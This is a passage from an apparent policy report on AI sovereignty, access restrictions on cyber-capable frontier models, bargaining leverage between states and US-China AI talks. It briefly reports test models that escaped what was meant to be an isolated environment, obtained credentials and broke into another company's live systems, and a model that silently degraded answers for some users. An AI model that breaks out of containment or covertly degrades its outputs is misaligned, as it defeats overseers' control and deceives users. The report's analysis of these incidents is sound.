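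They think the same motive applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no promise to keep GPS running could be fully credible. With AI, a private company also stands between the two governments, and it has obligations to its shareholders and creditors. A GPS receiver only receives signals, while someone using an AI model has to send it questions, which may contain secrets.

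Galileo helps explain why allies want their own AI, but it doesn't show that they can get it. Finding a ship's position changed little as a task between 2002 and 2026, so Europe could take 14 years and still finish with a system as good as GPS. But if a European AI model took just two years to reach today's frontier, a frontier training run would by then cost about twelve times as much on the recent trend.

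Europe kept using GPS after it built its own system, Galileo. Most smartphones use both and keep working if one fails. A state could aim for something similar in AI by keeping a weaker model ready while using the best foreign one.

### Guarantees, open models and shared projects

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access. A producer state would publish its criteria for restrictions, consult its allies before acting and exempt their cyber defenders. CNAS likewise urges Washington to make access to American AI more predictable. But a government is most likely to break such a promise in an emergency, when its allies most need it. In June the United States responded to a reported bypass with a worldwide shutdown that did not exempt allies. A guarantee may also come with conditions, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted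 in its AI partnership with the United States.

Using several suppliers helps only if the same government can't restrict all of them. While Anthropic's models were under restriction, OpenAI also had to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A country that had contracts with both companies would have had trouble getting the newest model from either. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest using suppliers from different producer states, but many Western governments would hesitate to let a Chinese company's service inspect their networks.

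A state that runs an open-weight model itself does not need a foreign service. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that such models attract customers because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of a copy that a state has already downloaded, but China could stop its companies from releasing their next models. In July 2026 the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the models' parameters themselves and buy enough hardware to run them, since a download site can close as easily as a developer's service.

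Even then, the model would be about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking, and its owner would have to trust that the developer had hidden nothing in it. A defence ministry would find that hard with a Chinese model. Keeping the model on an isolated network would stop it from sending secrets abroad, but the developer might still have trained it to overlook certain software flaws.

Small states could also share the cost. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger when they work together, as earlier cyber crises showed. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories", large AI data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, an American site with some 550,000. The EU would also have to import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity.

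Shared projects also make states dependent on their partners, who may disagree about who gets priority in a crisis or fall out altogether. Britain helped to pay for Galileo, then lost access to its secure government signal after leaving the EU. It considered building its own satellite navigation system but dropped the plan in 2020.

### What five countries had built by late 2026

France, South Korea, Japan, India and Britain all had AI programmes by late 2026, but most were for general use. Their governments have published little about using them in cyber operations, and some of that work is probably secret.

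France has the strongest domestic developer of the five. Governments building national models use models from the French company Mistral about as often as Google's open models, and only Meta's are more popular. CNAS also records a French defence AI programme, and in 2024 the French defence ministry ordered a classified AI supercomputer from the French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. France could therefore run a French model on secret military data without a foreign developer's permission, but it would depend on an American supplier for new hardware.

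South Korea's A.X K1 shows how much a determined state can do below the frontier. SK Telecom and its partners trained the 519-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 73 days, using up to 1,536 chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the main training run would have cost at most about $8 million. Anyone can download the model, so Korean agencies could adapt it for defensive work. Its designers, however, aimed to serve Korean language and culture and to reduce reliance on foreign models in industry and government.

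Japan is among the largest investors in the index. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its approach as a selective fallback, with domestic models and computing power for particular needs while it remains part of global supply chains. This would suit cyber defence well, but spending totals don't show whether Japanese defenders could switch to a domestic model on the day they lost access to a foreign one.

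India had 11 projects, more than any other country, and added four computing programmes in the first half of 2026. Its government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages and used in health and education. These models give India control over services for its own citizens. There is no public evidence that they can find or exploit software flaws as well as the Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download.

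Britain has done the most public work on cyber security. AISI tests models, and the NCSC has a blueprint called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses in systems while others defended them. Neither gives Britain a frontier model. A group of British companies was building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. But Isambard-AI draws about five megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. AISI needs American companies' cooperation to test their closed models with the safeguards off, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

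## How AI capability becomes bargaining leverage between states

A state with advanced AI can pressure another state by threatening to hack it or by deciding whether it may use the AI. Premise 6, that states will compete for the bargaining power AI gives them, covers both.

### Bargaining with a secret weapon

War is expensive, so two states that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them.

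Suppose states A and B are arguing over a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of seabed. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses of a for A and b for B. By fighting, A expects to end up with p − a, and B with 1 − p − b. If they divide the prize instead and A gets a share x, A does at least as well as in a war when x is at least p − a, and B does when x is at most p + b. Any split between those two numbers is better for both than war, and the range is a + b wide.

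If A and B are equally likely to win a war and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, they can settle on anything that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose A's AI then finds a way to disable B's military communications, which raises A's chance of winning to 0.75. A now expects 0.65 from a war and won't accept less. B doesn't know about the discovery, so it still won't give A more than 0.6. They go to war, although B would have given A 0.7 if it had known.

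| Situation | A's chance of winning | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has no special capability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A has one and hides it | 0.75, though B thinks 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| A reveals it and B can't respond | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| A reveals it and B repairs its networks | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

A could tell B about the capability, but B could then repair its networks. If the repairs cut A's odds to 0.55, A loses four-fifths of its gain. The most it can then get from B is 0.65, which is what it expected from a surprise attack. If the two states normally settle in the middle of the range, A gets 0.55 and would have done better to attack. In that case, revealing the capability is better than attacking only if A's odds stay above 0.65, which means B's repairs must undo less than two-fifths of the gain.

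A could instead announce that it has a powerful weapon and refuse to describe it, but a state with no such weapon would make the same announcement. Suppose B can make one final offer. If it offers 0.65 of the prize, A accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and B keeps 0.35. If B offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is bluffing, but when A has the weapon, there is a war and B can expect only 0.15. The larger offer is better for B only if it thinks the chance that A has the weapon is above 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. A bluffer that convinces B the chance is above 56% gains an extra quarter of the prize, so B has good reason to discount what A tells it.

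The example assumes a very effective cyberattack, because a hidden capability rules out a settlement only if it raises A's odds by more than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. Even Russia's attack on Viasat didn't come close to deciding the war in Ukraine. If A's discovery raised its odds by only 0.05, A would accept 0.45, B would concede up to 0.6, and they would probably settle without B ever learning about the discovery. For two nuclear powers, the costs of war are enormous compared with almost any prize, so the range of possible settlements is very wide, and a secret capability would have to threaten the nuclear forces themselves to rule out a settlement.

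Fearon also explains how war can break out even when neither side has hidden information. Suppose B knows exactly what A can do but will have an equally good model in six months, when the odds will return to even. B offers A 0.7 today, but A knows that once the odds are even, B can threaten war to take back anything above 0.6. If A attacks now and wins, it keeps the prize, so it expects 0.65 from fighting and at most 0.6 in the long run from accepting the offer. Ignoring what A would gain from the offer in the meantime, it should attack. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Leads in AI hacking seem to last about half a year, so they may give the leader more reason to hurry than to bargain, unless it can get a concession that its rival can't easily take back.

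### Control of the hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the other kind of leverage in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, and each bank joined largely because the others were already there. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began examining SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

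To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operators. Many states don't have these laws and agencies.

Frontier AI fits this account fairly well. A handful of companies in two countries run the best models, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could make one of them shut out foreigners. The companies can also see what their customers ask, which is how Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski call access to the best models a privilege that the producer state can withdraw in days, even from its allies.

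The comparison with SWIFT is weaker in one respect, because a bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connection to other banks, while a security analyst gets the same help from a model whether or not anyone in another country uses it. The AI companies owe their position to the cost of training frontier models, and a customer can leave once a competitor offers a comparable one. Woodward and Rogoyski quote the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop competitors from overtaking them.

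The United States can withdraw access to AI models only from countries that have it. Anthropic already keeps its models from China, so Washington can't threaten to cut Beijing off from them. It can offer access as a concession, but American officials want Chinese companies to learn less from American models. This leverage therefore works best on allies, whom Washington has the least reason to coerce.

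### Allies ask for Mythos

European governments and EU institutions wanted Mythos for cyber defence, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. In early June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The directive later that month reversed much of this expansion, and the US government lifted its controls only a week before NATO's leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes President Trump as arriving with unusual leverage because his government decided which allies would get the most advanced AI.

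An official told Politico that the alliance's closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, and she expected the real talks to take place outside the formal sessions. The State Department's cyber bureau was being reorganised and wasn't sending anyone. US senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to go partly to reassure the allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

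There is no public evidence that Washington asked for anything in return for Mythos, though it could have sought concessions such as higher military spending or the removal of Chinese equipment from telephone networks. The United Arab Emirates is a much clearer case of a state making a concession to gain access. It accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

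The American government also wanted its allies to use American AI. A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". The United States can't refuse them service for long without defeating this policy, and the allies know it. The allies' weakness also worries Washington because an intruder in one ally's network may find NATO's plans there.

### China's proposed controls

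On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

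The American order of June stopped foreigners from using a service. China's draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese services but control the installation of models abroad. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this would keep foreign customers connected to the hub, where a Chinese company could see their questions and later cut them off.

Open-weight models have so far given China influence but little ability to cut off other countries' access. A licensing system would let Beijing decide who gets the next version. But it is hard to say how much power China would gain, since the exemptions cover the models that foreigners use most. If China restricted those too, its models would lose their main advantage over American ones, which is that nobody can switch them off.

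### Does refusal drive customers away?

A common reply is that a state can use a hub as leverage only a few times before its customers find another supplier. Matthew Ferren made this argument for the Council on Foreign Relations during the June shutdown. He thinks allies won't adopt American models if Washington restricts them without warning, or if developers can quietly make them worse. A recent example of the second worry came on 11 June, when Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it.

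Some customers are seeking alternatives. The French developer Mistral has formed an alliance with Helsing, a European defence company, to build military AI. China has gone further with American chips. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, the Commerce Department reportedly licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, but by May 2026 none had reportedly arrived because Beijing restricted the purchases. Threatening to withhold chips gives the United States little leverage over a country that already refuses to buy them.

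The history of rare earths suggests that the process can be slow, however. When China halted exports in 2010, other countries responded by investing in production elsewhere. Yet fifteen years later, in 2025, China could still cause serious shortages by restricting rare earths in response to American tariffs. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in September 2026 the two governments were still trying to bring shipments back to appropriate levels.

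AI customers can probably switch suppliers faster than buyers of rare earths, since they don't need to open a mine. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that experts soon saw that other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would soon have capabilities like those of Mythos. But a customer under attack can't find an equally good model within a week.

The timing of cut-offs therefore matters more than their number. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to a ministry, and a weaker one that the ministry can run itself is worth 80. The ministry loses about 5 from a 19-day shutdown in a year without an attack, so it keeps the American model. If it would lose 200 from a shutdown during an attack, it should switch once it expects that to happen more than once in ten years. If it kept the weaker model only as a spare, the American company would lose no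 business, but Washington would gain much less leverage by threatening to cut the ministry off.

The reply is right that refusing access erodes leverage, but it often overstates how quickly. A refusal can win a concession while the customer has no substitute, though each refusal shortens that period.

### What China feared and what it got

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing were increasingly worried about Mythos. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, says the officials saw such models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for ordinary purposes. The reports rely on unnamed sources. But in September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote publicly that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of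 a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he didn't claim anyone had used either model against China.

The fear was evidently real, or at least someone saw a use in publishing it. In Fearon's model, B should offer A more if it believes A has the weapon. China seems to have offered no concessions on hacking. According to InternetUA, Chinese officials drew up possible responses, such as sanctions on American developers, in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. They also wanted a friendly atmosphere for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and a "mutually beneficial" approach to AI talks.

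Xi and Trump had already met in Beijing in May but made little progress on AI or hacking. Trump said afterwards that he had raised cyberattacks and that Xi had replied by talking about American ones. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters. CSIS considers the remark a notable concession because it put American hacking on the same level as China's. It could also simply be an accurate description of what both countries' intelligence services do.

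CSIS also describes an apparently successful use of leverage. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Officials feared that sanctions would damage a trade deal. China's importance to American trade, rather than the data its hackers had stolen, protected it from punishment.

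Before the September summit, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Washington would raise AI-directed cyberattacks (Stan, 2026, in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). China's state news agency reported that the two countries' trade negotiators had also discussed AI (Zhang, 2026, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, in *Before the first AI crisis*), but it produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

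*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither defines an incident. On the eve of the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what each side would have to report, or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

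The channel might be useful after an accident like one in July, when OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and got into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who failed to isolate the test. If the models had reached a Chinese ministry instead, a quick call from Washington could have prevented a crisis.

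The channel is much less promising for secret operations. Suppose an American agency loses control of an agent it planted in a Chinese power company. To warn Beijing, it would have to admit that the agent was there, so it might prefer to say nothing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", although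 Trump said the two had not gone into a definition of superintelligence.

Neither meeting appears to have produced any limit on hacking. A rule about major military actions would probably not cover an AI agent that copies files or installs a backdoor, and a human who approves a campaign of a thousand intrusions has arguably been involved in all of them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue should include exchanges on how to test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).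 Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Why hidden software is hard to limit

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and each promised not to hide its missiles from the other's satellites. The agreement worked because missile silos are large and slow to build, and because a photograph of a silo doesn't help anyone disable it.

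A stock of exploits has none of these properties. It may fit on a single drive, and a government that hands over one copy for destruction can keep another. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't reveal it.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that it makes the honest side vulnerable. For many weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions. To check that state A has no exploits for state B's power grid, B's inspectors would have to read all of A's exploits. B could then repair the flaws those exploits target, or use the same flaws against someone else. A has good reason to expect this, since American officials told newspapers in 1999 that their intelligence services had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces.

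States could try to limit the models instead of the exploits. But a model's hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, so banning models that hack well would also ban models that program well, along with the tools defenders use to find their own flaws. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, since chips and power stations are hard to hide, but it would soon be outdated. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If a treaty set its limit just low enough to prevent today's best hacking model, a state could train an equally capable one a year later with roughly a third of the permitted computing power.

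### Rules about targets

Rules about targets leave each state free to own whatever capabilities it likes. States might promise not to disrupt hospitals or enter one another's nuclear command networks. Such rules are much easier to verify than limits on capability, because nobody has to inspect any code, and people will notice if hospital computers fail across a whole country.

The advantage is smaller for intrusions that do no immediate damage. Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed in American infrastructure for years without causing an outage, so a rule against disruption would not have covered them. A rule against entering the networks would, but a state could not prove that it was complying, and violators would be hard to catch. An agreement about targets also leaves a rival's capability intact, so it has to hold even when a state has the strongest incentive to break it.

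The United States and China have tried a rule of this kind before. In September 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary spying. The security company FireEye recorded a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, though the fall had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Washington had reportedly been preparing economic sanctions in the weeks before the deal, so here too the pressure seems to have come from trade, although the bargain was about hacking.

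Wider agreements in 2026 mostly avoided both kinds of limit. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

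Alerts appear in both the Paris Call and the American-Chinese talks, probably because they are the easiest thing to promise. Neither arrangement requires anyone to give up a capability. A government or company can decide what to report, and it can report what its model did without revealing how.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a more ambitious request, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). An independent body might ease the inspection problem a little, because A may be more willing to show its secrets to a neutral inspector than to B. But A would still have to trust the inspectors not to leak, and the people best able to judge a stock of exploits mostly work, or used to work, for intelligence agencies.
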